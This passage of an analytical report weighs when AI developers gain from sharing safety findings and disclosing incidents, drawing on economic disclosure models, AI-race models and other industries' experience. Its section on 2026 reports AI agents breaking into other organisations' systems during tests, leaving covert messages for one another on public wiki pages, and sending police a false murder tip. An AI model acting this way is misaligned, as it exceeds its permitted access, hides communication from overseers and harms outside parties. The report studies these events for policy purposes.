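The developer doesn't have to predict whether the rival will use the fix. A rival that ignores it becomes no safer but also wins no customers, so E and H shrink together. The developer also mostly doesn't have to predict how long the rival would take to find the flaw by itself. If that would take three periods instead of one, sharing costs 69 instead of 23, but it also reduces the risk for all three periods.

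With more rivals, the reduction in accident risk needed for the sharer to break even is only slightly larger. In the earlier market with six firms, telling all five rivals reduces the sharer's profit by 24.8, or about 5 per rival. If an accident at a rival costs the sharer the same proportion of its profit as the loss of 1,000 did with two firms, that loss is 184. The chance of an accident at each rival would then have to fall by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when there was only one rival.

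A developer that follows this rule will still withhold some findings that the public would want it to share. Suppose a fix reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and the accident would cost the developer 1,000 and everyone else another 9,000. The fix would prevent an average of 100 in damage, but only 10 of that would be the developer's own loss. The developer would need to save at least 23 to share the fix out of self-interest.

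E is likely to be larger than H for frequent, visible failures that customers blame on one company, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot. H is likely to be larger for a flaw that might let models evade human control, because customers would rarely notice that a rival had fixed it and a serious failure could hurt every developer. Findings about prompt injection fall in between, because an attack on one company's agents could also frighten other companies' customers.

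### Does sharing change who wins?

Scientists have a similar problem because they usually give credit for a discovery to whoever publishes first, even if a competitor was only days behind. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), the philosopher Michael Strevens asks why competing research teams would agree to share their work before one of them has made the discovery. "Communism" in the title refers to the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that scientific findings belong to the whole community.

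Suppose team A would need three years on average to make a discovery and team B would need six. If each team's chance of succeeding stays constant over time, A finishes first two times out of three, and the first discovery comes after two years on average. If the teams share their results and both work twice as fast, society benefits because the discovery comes after one year on average, and neither team is less likely to win because A still finishes first two times out of three.

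Each team would do even better if it received the others' results and kept its own. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Strevens proposes a social contract that commits every team to share. All teams would be willing to sign it, because each does better when all share than when none do.

Heesen thinks scientists often have a reason to share even without a contract. Large projects usually consist of several smaller discoveries, and a team can claim credit for each by publishing it, but the team then loses its head start on the next stage. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes, who published the theory behind the laser, seem to have lost the race to build a working one partly because their paper encouraged other teams.

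A simple version of Heesen's model has two equally fast teams and two equally difficult stages, each worth half the credit. One team has just finished the first stage. If it publishes, it gets 50% of the credit immediately and has an even chance of getting the other 50%, for an average of 75%.

If a team keeps its first-stage result secret, it has an even chance of finishing the second stage before its rival finishes the first, in which case it gets all the credit. Otherwise, the rival publishes the first stage, and the team has an even chance of getting the other half of the credit. Secrecy therefore earns the team 62.5% of the credit on average, which is less than it would get by publishing, so it should publish.

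Secrecy can be better if most of the credit comes at the end. Suppose the first stage is worth only 10% of the credit. Publishing it immediately earns an average of 55% of the total, while keeping it secret earns 72.5%. In this example, publishing is better only if the first stage is worth more than a third of the credit. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, proves that if credit is proportional to difficulty, the only equilibrium is for everyone to share each stage immediately.

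AI developers don't seem to meet that condition. They earn most of their money at the end, when they sell a finished model, and little from the discoveries that made it possible. So Heesen's argument gives them little reason to publish research that makes models more capable.

Strevens's argument is more promising for safety research. If a safety finding makes every developer's model safer without bringing anyone's release forward, sharing it doesn't change who wins. Developers could then agree to pool their safety findings and keep the rest of their research private. They would still need a reason to make the effort, but any worry about a rival having an accident would be enough.

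The argument fails if sharing helps one developer more than another. Suppose the shared results cut team A's average time from 36 months to 18 and team B's from 72 months to 24. A's chance of finishing first falls from 67% to 57%, so A may prefer to keep its results private.

Sharing a safety finding can help a rival release its model sooner, even if the finding contains nothing about how to make models more capable. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three months and its rival plans to release one in five, because the rival still has four months of safety work to do. If the developer shares a fix that cuts this work to one month, the rival can release in two months and will be first. Sharing the fix would have been harmless if safety work had not been holding up the rival's release.

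Some safety findings also make models more capable, as training on human feedback did. A contract that treats every company equally may still seem unequal to those who have to sign it, because each company's leaders may believe that they are ahead and would give away more than they received.

### Shared danger in models of an AI race

Strevens and Heesen leave out the possibility that the winning discovery is dangerous. Several models of AI development include it, and in all of them a disaster hurts competitors as well as the developer that caused it. That should make H large. But none of these models includes a developer's decision about whether to share a safety finding with a rival.

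| Model | What the competitors choose | How sharing enters |
|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How much performance to give up for safety | Competitors may learn how capable the others are |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | It doesn't |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop | Both firms face the same level of safety knowledge, which grows at a fixed rate |
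| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | How much computing power to spend on making models more capable | In one version, labs publish findings that make models more capable |

In the 2022 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, competitors may or may not know how capable the others are. Competitors who learn that they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who learn that they are close may take more risks to gain a small advantage. The second effect is stronger only when small advantages almost always decide who wins. When luck matters more, it is usually safer if all competitors know each other's capabilities.

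Emery-Xu and colleagues also vary how much the eventual loser's safety affects the overall risk. When it matters more, a competitor that is behind has more reason to be careful, because it can cause a disaster without winning. But every competitor also gets less of the benefit of its own safety efforts and is tempted to rely on the others. The second effect is stronger, so the risk rises. The researchers suggest that sharing safety knowledge with the leader might help, but nobody does so in the model.

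*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, every company knows that it would suffer from a catastrophe no matter who caused it. If there are enough competitors, they still keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a company that stayed out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

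A company that keeps racing because dropping out wouldn't stop the others from causing a disaster should still want its rivals to be safer. Sharing a useful safety finding would make a disaster less likely. So H can be high even in a reckless race.

The effect of sharing might depend on how many companies there are. A free safety finding resembles extra resources, because the recipient can spend the money it saves on something else. In the model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are only a few companies, but above a certain number it makes AGI less safe. The comparison is imperfect because companies can spend extra resources directly on speed, whereas a safety finding frees up only what they would have spent looking for it.

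*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* can be used to estimate H and E on the same scale. In its main scenario, three equally advanced labs face a 75% chance that a catastrophe will destroy them all. If they survive, one of them wins a prize worth three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08.

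Suppose a lab shares a safety finding that lets both rivals finish one month sooner. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which reduces its expected earnings by 2.5% if everyone survives. To offset that loss, the finding would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 0.6 percentage points, from 75% to 74.4%. If the chance started at 25% and everything else stayed the same, the required reduction would be 1.9 points.

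On these figures, sharing is worthwhile even for findings that help rivals somewhat in the race. But the 75%, the size of the prize and the labs' initial speed are all assumptions. The calculation also treats the payoff as a single prize at the end, while real developers earn money from customers in the meantime and could lose some of it by sharing.

### If a safer rival goes faster

A developer might also hesitate to share because a rival with better safety techniques may use them to develop more powerful models sooner, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In that case, sharing could increase the danger.

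The same November 2026 paper examines what happens when each month of safety research produces more knowledge. Sharing could have this effect, because labs that exchange findings don't have to repeat each other's work. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario both if the labs keep their original speed and if they choose a new one.

| Safety knowledge gained each month | Chance of catastrophe at the original speed | Chance when labs choose their speed |
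|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 75% | 75% |
| 25% more | 63% | 66% |
| 50% more | 51% | 59% |
| Twice as much | 32% | 44% |

With 25% more safety knowledge, the labs go faster, raising the share of computing power they use to make models more capable from 50% to 61%. This cancels about a quarter of the improvement. In the cases the paper reports, the loss is never more than about a third, and the chance of catastrophe still falls.

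Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while a safety threshold rises at speed g, which is always less than 1. The firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits only if the more advanced firm goes above the threshold. They can race at full speed or slow down to stay level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

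A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind studied keeps them pacing forever.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium.
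- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.4. When safety advances at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5), λ is below the lower limit of 0.5, so the firms race. When g is 0.75, λ is between the limits of 0.25 and 0.5, so pacing becomes possible. When g is 0.9, λ is above the upper limit of 0.2, so only pacing is possible.

Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets firms that stay at the threshold grow faster, so they have less to gain by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this reduction in the gain from racing is at least as strong an effect as the reduction in danger. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development, if the risk starts at zero and rises steadily as the leader moves further above the threshold.

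The two papers probably disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a safe speed exists. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can avoid all danger by staying at the threshold, so they give up less by being cautious when the threshold is higher. In the other paper, any progress carries some risk. Once the labs know more about safety, another month of delay removes less danger, so they have less reason to wait.

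Neither model lets one firm have better safety knowledge than the other. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold is the same for both firms and outside their control, which in effect assumes that the firms already share everything relevant. The models therefore suggest how an industry with more safety knowledge might behave, but they don't show what one developer would gain by giving a finding to a rival that lacks it.

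Before sharing a finding, the developer can compare how much it would reduce the risk of each of the rival's releases with how much it would increase the number of releases. If a fix reduces the chance of an accident by 30% per release and the rival releases 20% more often, the expected number of accidents falls by 16% (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84). The rival would have to release about 43% more often to cancel out the benefit. A small fix that removes the last obstacle to a release could easily increase the overall risk, because the rival would not have made that release without it.

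Even if the overall risk falls, a faster rival takes more customers, so E must include the sales the rival gains by releasing its model sooner as well as those it gains by making the model safer. Including these sales could mean that a finding is no longer worth sharing. In the two-firm example with a possible loss of 1,000, a fix that reduces the chance of an accident by 2.4 percentage points is barely worth sharing when E is 23. If an earlier release raises E to 30, the fix would have to reduce the chance by three points.

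Keeping the finding secret could also make a rival more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants' choices also depended on what their opponent had done before, not only on their own taste for risk. If companies behave similarly, a developer that uses a secret technique to pull ahead may lead its rivals to develop less safely. The experiment doesn't show whether they would also do so after falling behind on safety alone.

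The risk of speeding up a rival is greatest when a developer shares findings about models the rival has not yet released. A fix for a model already in use makes it safer without bringing its release forward, so a developer can share the fix with less concern about falling behind.

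## What does it cost a developer to reveal that something went wrong?

Anyone who hears about a fix also learns that the AI model needed one. The exposure cost, X, comes from what a finding implies about the developer that owns it, so it can be very large even when rivals learn nothing useful. X includes the leakage cost in Gal-Or and Ghose's model.

X covers only the extra cost of revealing the problem. If an agent damages another company's servers, the developer may have to pay for repairs whether or not it tells the public. X also excludes costs that the developer would have faced anyway because somebody else was going to reveal the problem. Let D be the cost if the developer reveals it, K the cost if an outsider does, and q the chance that an outsider will. Then

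X = D − q × K

Suppose a developer would lose $20 million by disclosing a failure, and $50 million if it hid the failure and someone else exposed it. If nobody else will ever find out, disclosing costs $20 million more than staying silent. If the chance of exposure is 30%, staying silent costs $15 million on average, so disclosing costs only $5 million more. If the chance is 50%, staying silent costs $25 million on average, so disclosing saves the developer $5 million.

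### Why silence should not protect anyone

Customers can also draw conclusions from silence. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesperson who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. If customers notice when the salesperson is withholding something, they assume the worst, so the salesperson does best by revealing everything. Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument.

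Suppose three developers have each tested how often their agent obeys hidden instructions. If customers knew the results, they would pay 100 a month for A's agent, 60 for B's and 50 for C's. But they know only that all three developers have results. If nobody publishes, customers will pay the average, 70, for each agent.

A publishes because it can get 100 by doing so. Customers then know that the silent developers are B and C, and pay each of them 55. B now gains by publishing too, because it gets 60. That leaves only C, and customers pay it 50 whether it publishes or not. Economists call this unravelling. C gets 20 less than it did at the start, but only because the other two published, so revealing its own result costs it nothing.

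Milgrom also considers customers who have time to look at only some of the facts. The salesperson shows them the most favourable ones, and the customers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A developer that runs 50 tests could likewise describe only the ten most favourable results when it launches a model. A sceptical customer would then assume that the other 40 results are no better than the worst of those ten.

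### When publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. A firm then discloses only news good enough to cover the cost, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

If publishing costs each of the three developers 15, A still publishes because it keeps 85. B would keep only 45, less than the 50 it would get even if customers mistook it for C. B and C therefore stay silent, and customers pay each of them 55. If publishing cost 50, A would stay silent too, and customers would pay each developer 70.

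Smith points out that a firm in this position would like to commit to never disclosing. Before the developers know their results, each can expect 70 on average if nobody publishes, but only 65 if the one with the best result loses 15 by publishing it. Disclosure may still benefit the public, since other firms can use what is published.

Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms them more. A developer should therefore find a clear test result harder to withhold than a tester's vague impression.

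Verrecchia's explanation fits red-teaming results. The large developers say they attack their own models before release, so customers know that results exist. The main costs of publishing them are E and S, since rivals can copy the repair and attackers can work around the defence. These costs give a developer an innocent reason to stay silent, so customers can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad result or protecting a good test.

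### When outsiders don't know whether there is anything to reveal

Firms also withhold information that competitors couldn't use. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. In the one Smith's lecture describes, investors don't know whether a manager has any news, and a manager with none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet, and investors can't tell them from a manager with no news.

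Suppose one developer in ten has had a serious incident, and customers would pay 100 to a developer that has not had one and 40 to a developer that has. If no developer reveals anything, customers can't tell them apart and pay each one the average, 94. A developer that reveals its incident then gets 40 instead of 94. Developers without incidents each get only 6 less than they would if customers knew their records, but they have no way to show that they deserve more.

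Incidents fit this account well. A company can publish a good test score, but it can hardly prove that none of its agents ever did anything wrong, and it may not know whether any did. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes how Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts of its tests for unauthorised break-ins. The search found three and missed a fourth.

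A developer could hide some bad red-teaming results by staying silent and letting outsiders suppose that a test for dangerous behaviour had produced no clear answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one.

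When one company discloses a problem, others can lose less by disclosing their own. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, mention that when Citibank reported defaults on its loans to poor countries, other banks followed with similar announcements. In the example above, suppose customers hear of one incident and conclude that half of all developers have probably had one. They will then pay a silent developer only 70, so disclosing an incident costs 30 instead of 54.

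### What happens to share prices

The best data on what companies lose when a failure becomes public come from computer security. In an event study of 43 breaches at American companies reported in newspapers, Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) compared how each company's shares moved around the announcement with the movement expected given the rest of the market. They found only limited evidence that shares fell overall. Shares fell by about 5.5% when intruders had reached confidential data, but did not change significantly after other breaches.

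Later studies mostly found smaller effects. *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth* (Gatzlaff and McCullough, 2010) examined 77 breaches of personal data between 2004 and 2006 and found a significant fall in market value. *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information* (Tanimura and Wehrly) found an average fall of 0.23% on the first announcement of 152 incidents, or $23 million for a company worth $10 billion. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* found no significant fall. Other estimates are as high as 2.1% within two days.

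Part of the disagreement probably comes from grouping together different kinds of companies and breaches. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) found worse stock market reactions for firms that the public expects to protect privacy and for firms in sectors more exposed to attack. An AI developer whose customers let its agents read their email seems to belong among the companies that suffer most.

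These figures overstate the cost of disclosure, because investors usually learn about the breach and its consequences at the same moment. A fall in the share price therefore includes the expected cost of repairs and compensation, which the company would bear anyway. Tanimura and Wehrly tried to separate these direct costs from reputational damage and concluded that the direct costs matter more. Companies that lost customers' data suffered no reputational penalty on average, although companies that lost employees' data did. Lawsuits also appear to be uncommon. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities*, by Choi, Salem and colleagues, cites earlier research suggesting that only 4% of reported data breaches led to litigation in American federal courts.

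A developer deciding whether to disclose a failure needs to know how investors react to concealment as well as to disclosure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018) compares attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they concealed and outsiders later discovered. Shares fell by 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month after outsiders discovered a concealed one.

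If both figures applied to the same attack, D would be 0.72 and K about 3.6, and a company would do better to disclose whenever the chance of discovery was above 20%. But the researchers take the gap mainly as a sign that companies hide their worst attacks. If severity explains the whole gap, K is no larger than D, and a company loses less by staying silent unless discovery is certain. The researchers also estimate that managers disclose once investors already see a 40% chance that an attack has happened, by which point silence offers much less protection.

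Gatzlaff and McCullough found that share prices fell further when companies were less forthcoming about the details, which gives a little more support for candour. Evidence on software flaws counts against it. Vendors' shares fall by about 0.6% on average when a flaw in their products is announced. The fall is larger if the vendor has no patch ready, but not if an outsider, rather than the vendor, found the flaw. A developer may therefore save more by repairing its model before it publishes a flaw than by publishing before an outsider does.

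All this evidence may understate what an AI developer risks. In most data breaches, the company is a victim of criminals, and investors can partly excuse it. When a developer's own agent breaks into someone else's computers, the developer looks more like the culprit, and the agent is also the product it sells.

### The disclosures of 2026

From July to October 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The table draws on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

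| Developer | What its models did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July | OpenAI announced it on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face had detected an intrusion |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic announced it on 30 July after searching its own records |
| Meta | Broke into another company during a test | Meta confirmed it in August after a report by The Information |
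| Google | Broke into three companies during a test in May | Google confirmed it on 18 September after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI | Got into an Australian portal for health statistics on 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July | Anthropic reported it on 9 October |

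The sequence of disclosures from OpenAI to Anthropic to Meta resembles the banks' announcements. But Anthropic may have come forward simply because OpenAI's case prompted it to search its records. Three of the four developers also shared a tester, the security company Irregular. It ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models got out, and said that the Meta case involved a problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

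Anthropic's announcements are the clearest cases of voluntary disclosure in the table. OpenAI volunteered other cases, including the six reports it released in September, but in the July case Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion into its systems. If OpenAI had kept quiet, there was presumably a high chance that someone would trace the attack to its agents. That chance was probably lower for Anthropic's three break-ins, so X was probably larger.

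Many more cases remain private. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*, citing Axios, describes investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers into tens of thousands of incidents. Some were deliberate tests, so the number is a poor measure of the harm done. Outsiders can still tell that incidents are common, but not which developers had the worst ones.

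### What followed, and what caused it

Much of the burden on OpenAI came from the incident itself rather than from disclosing it. OpenAI had to search its agents' activity logs and by late September had notified more than 100 organisations. Some of its agents had left messages for one another on public wiki pages, which then needed cleaning up. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* adds that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models the day after it reported that its agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. Public pressure may have contributed to the pause, but discovering such behaviour would have been a good reason to stop anyway.

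California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit is over the attack itself rather than OpenAI's disclosure of it. OpenAI's published account may have made the state's case easier to prepare, and only whatever this added to OpenAI's costs would count as a cost of disclosure.

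Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Anthropic and Google both had models that broke into several organisations during tests, and neither case approached the scale of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic announced its incidents unprompted, whereas Google confirmed its own about four months later, when a newspaper asked. Yet the reported plans concern Anthropic and not Google. The Commission may have other reasons for its choice, and it could still investigate Google, but so far regulators have shown little sign of rewarding Anthropic for coming forward.

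Governments also responded to the industry as a whole. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* describes a call on 21 September by leaders of the European Union and 20 other countries for international oversight of the most advanced models. Eight days later, six companies signed a White House accord committing them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Infosecurity Magazine links its wording on models that hack other systems to the earlier disclosures. The accord is voluntary, but it applies equally to xAI and Nvidia and to the companies that had reported incidents. When one developer's disclosure leads to demands on the whole industry, its rivals bear part of the cost, and X includes only the developer's own share.

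OpenAI also drew criticism for disclosing late. The public heard about its agent's entry into the Australian portal 98 days after it happened, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that its disclosures had been slower than it wanted. Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow* quotes his explanation that OpenAI was trying to understand enormous activity logs and work with the affected organisations. But a company that reports quickly will sometimes have to correct itself. Anthropic's search missed the fourth break-in partly because the company wanted to disclose the others quickly.

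### What candour has gained

Anthropic found that fourth break-in, which dated from January, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Its internal search had missed the break-in, so what Anthropic learned about its own model was a return (R) on sharing. Outsiders helped OpenAI in a similar way, though less comfortably. Reuters, drawing on six independent investigators, identified ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to leave messages. Developers can also gain from showing outsiders their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

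Charnock and colleagues also expect disclosure to build trust, because it creates a record against which outsiders can check a company's later claims. They admit that careful wording can't remove every risk. A developer can limit the damage to its reputation by publishing only a summary of how much freedom it gives its internal models, but a regulator who sees the details may still object. Charnock and colleagues think the developer should want to hear those objections before a bad practice leads to an accident or a penalty.

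Evidence that customers reward candour is harder to find. Share prices would be a poor guide for Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. Smith notes that managers in ordinary companies disclose bad news more often than simple models predict, perhaps to earn a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits over late disclosure. AI developers may have similar motives, and a reputation for openness is more useful to a company that expects more incidents.

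### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who discover a problem may also face consequences for revealing it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

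In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. If they are right, the effect could extend beyond what OpenAI itself announces, because outsiders also learn about undisclosed incidents from employees. When employees are afraid to talk, q falls, and a developer has less reason to disclose an incident voluntarily.

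## What happened when competing firms in other industries pooled such information?

Companies in computer security, steel, aviation and nuclear power have also had to decide whether to share useful information with competitors. Some refused even when researchers could estimate how much the harm cost. Others have shared for decades, usually under rules that limit what a contributor can lose.

### Fake bank websites

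In a phishing attack, criminals lead people to a fake website, often a copy of a bank's, and collect the passwords they type in. Banks hire take-down companies to find these sites and get them removed. Each company keeps a running list, called a feed, of the sites it has found. In 2007, the companies did not share their feeds with one another, so one could find a site impersonating a competitor's client and the competitor might never hear of it.

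Moore and Clayton measured the effect in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008). They obtained feeds from two take-down companies, A and B, and from other sources such as PhishTank, a public list compiled by volunteers. They monitored every site until it disappeared, which let them compare sites that the hired company knew about with sites that only others had found. The table gives results for the last three months of 2007 from Moore's thesis, *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks* (2008).

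| Who found the fake site | Sites copying A's 53 clients | Average lifetime | Sites copying B's 66 clients | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hired company | 2,267 | 13 hours | 1,540 | 16 hours |
| The hired company, then another source | 395 | 39 hours | 443 | 26 hours |
| Another source, then the hired company | 2,225 | 51 hours | 80 | 31 hours |
| Only another source | 2,219 | 112 hours | 115 | 43 hours |

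Sites that A never found lasted about four days longer than those that only A found. Of the sites A missed, 12.5% stayed up for more than a week, compared with 3.2% of those it knew about. The sites A missed came from public lists as well as from B, so A and B could not have closed the whole gap by swapping feeds.

The comparison is observational, and it probably makes the first row look better than it should, because a site that A removed within hours had little time to appear in anyone else's feed. Most of the difference also comes from a minority of sites that stayed up much longer, since half of the sites A missed were gone within about 20 hours. But the same pattern appeared when a company dealt with attacks on its own brands. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, studied fake copies of a large online business's website in January 2008. Copies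 on free web hosting lasted 4 hours on average if the business knew about them and 115 hours if it didn't.

To estimate the losses, Moore assumed that a site has 8.5 victims before anyone detects it and another 8.5 for each day it stays up, and that each victim costs $572. If A had known about the 2,219 sites it missed, each site would have come down about 98 hours sooner, preventing 35 victims per site and $44 million in losses overall. The sites A learned about late add $18 million. Not sharing therefore accounted for $62 million of the $117 million at risk among A's clients over three months. For B's clients, it accounted for only $0.8 million of $20 million.

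Moore and Clayton warn in their slides, *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (2008), that such totals come from multiplying several "fuzzy estimates". The published version put the annual figure for the two companies' clients at $326 million, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*.

Banks and their customers bore these losses, but the take-down companies decided whether to share. B had little to gain (a small R in the sharer's sum), because it missed or was slow to find only 9% of the sites that copied its clients, compared with 63% for A. It also had a sizable competitive edge to protect (E), since take-down companies advertise how complete their feeds are. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's prediction that the firm with more data will refuse to share unless the other firm contributes enough of its own.

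Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, objected in a comment on Light Blue Touchpaper that finding sites quickly takes a lot of investment, and that companies forced to give the results to weaker competitors would leave the market. Moore responded in *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, also on Light Blue Touchpaper, by proposing a members' club with a finder's fee. If A finds 200 sites that B needed and missed, and B finds 100 that A needed and missed, B pays A for the extra 100. The club would plant a few invented addresses in the shared feed to catch members who copied sites from it and claimed to have found them independently.

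Tyler Moore did not manage to persuade companies that take down fake websites to share information, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*. The companies told him they were open to sharing if they were compensated. PhishLabs, another company in the business, pointed out that internet providers often supply the emails that lead to fake sites under contracts that forbid passing the addresses on.

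Companies also did not always act promptly on sites they knew about. One gang, known as rock-phish, put fake pages for up to 25 banks on each web domain, so removing a domain protected all of those banks. Companies A and B tracked these domains constantly, but waited to act until the gang targeted their own clients. Domains launched on days when the gang targeted those clients lasted 41 to 48 hours on average, compared with 141 hours for domains launched on other days.

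Antivirus companies faced a similar choice but decided to share their virus samples. At first they too competed over whose product recognised the most viruses. According to Moore, trade magazines ran head-to-head tests whose results depended on which company had supplied the viruses, and this led to some sharing. By 2008 the industry considered it very bad manners to withhold a sample. Each company still develops its own way of detecting the virus, and they compete on price and customer support. Once every product recognised the same viruses, a private collection stopped being a selling point, so E depends partly on what an industry's customers compare.

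### Centres that ask members to share

The American government's 1998 initiative led to Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), non-profit bodies that collect reports of attacks from companies in one industry and pass on warnings. Membership is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015) describes how the centre for financial services sold tiers of membership, from a free one with limited benefits to one that cost $49,950 a year. The benefits a bank received depended on how much it paid rather than on what it reported.

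Firms often shared little information. The food industry's information-sharing centre closed because its members did not share enough. The council that represents the centres told government auditors that members could easily foresee the downsides of sharing but often found the benefits hard to see. A survey by New York State found that only 60% of large banking organisations and 25% of small ones belonged to the financial industry's centre.

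Gordon and colleagues' model of free-riding is one possible explanation. In an earlier note, *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches*, they distinguish between news of a threat and a method for stopping it. Firms are more tempted to free-ride on methods, because methods cost money to develop. The Congressional Research Service also cites fear of lawsuits and lost customers (X) and reluctance to help competitors (E). Nobody has measured how much each motive contributed, so we can't tell from these centres' record which part of the sum matters most.

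The financial centre has still helped its members handle floods of traffic meant to knock their websites offline. A bank gains little when such an attack succeeds against a competitor, and the same attackers may target it next, so it loses little E by sharing and may gain some H.

Firms sometimes failed to use information that they all had. The outline of the 2013 theft of card details from Target, an American retailer, was widely known, but Home Depot, another retailer, later suffered a similar attack. In both cases, the intruders got in through a supplier.

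### Access in return for contributions

VirusTotal, a free service owned by Google, lets anyone upload a suspicious file and see whether dozens of companies' antivirus scanners flag it. Security companies can also receive these results automatically. Some newer companies free-rode by using the results without contributing a scanner of their own.

On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal changed its rules to require any company that wanted the automatic results to add its scanner to the public service. VirusTotal (2016) explained that "everyone who benefits from the community also needs to give back to the community". New scanners also needed a certificate or independent reviews.

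Such a rule would remove the temptation to withhold in Naghizadeh and Liu's example of six firms. A firm that withheld would lose all access and get nothing, so it should disclose even if the firms will never deal with one another again.

According to SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry*, the rule worsened an existing feud between traditional antivirus companies and newer "next-generation" ones. Raimund Genes, Trend Micro's technology chief, welcomed the rule in *All in for security* and noted that it mostly affected the newer companies. Trend Micro had an interest in the outcome because it was a traditional company that already contributed.

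Some newer companies did join. VirusTotal (2017) announced a scanner from Cybereason, a next-generation company, in October 2017, 17 months after the rule changed. Cybereason may have wanted the publicity, however. The size of the rule's effect is unclear without a count of the companies that joined and those that gave up access.

A rule like this also works only for contributions the organiser can check. VirusTotal can check whether a company has supplied a scanner, but not whether it is the company's best one. Contributors also risk losing some secrecy-dependent value (S), because the author of a virus can upload it to see which scanners catch it.

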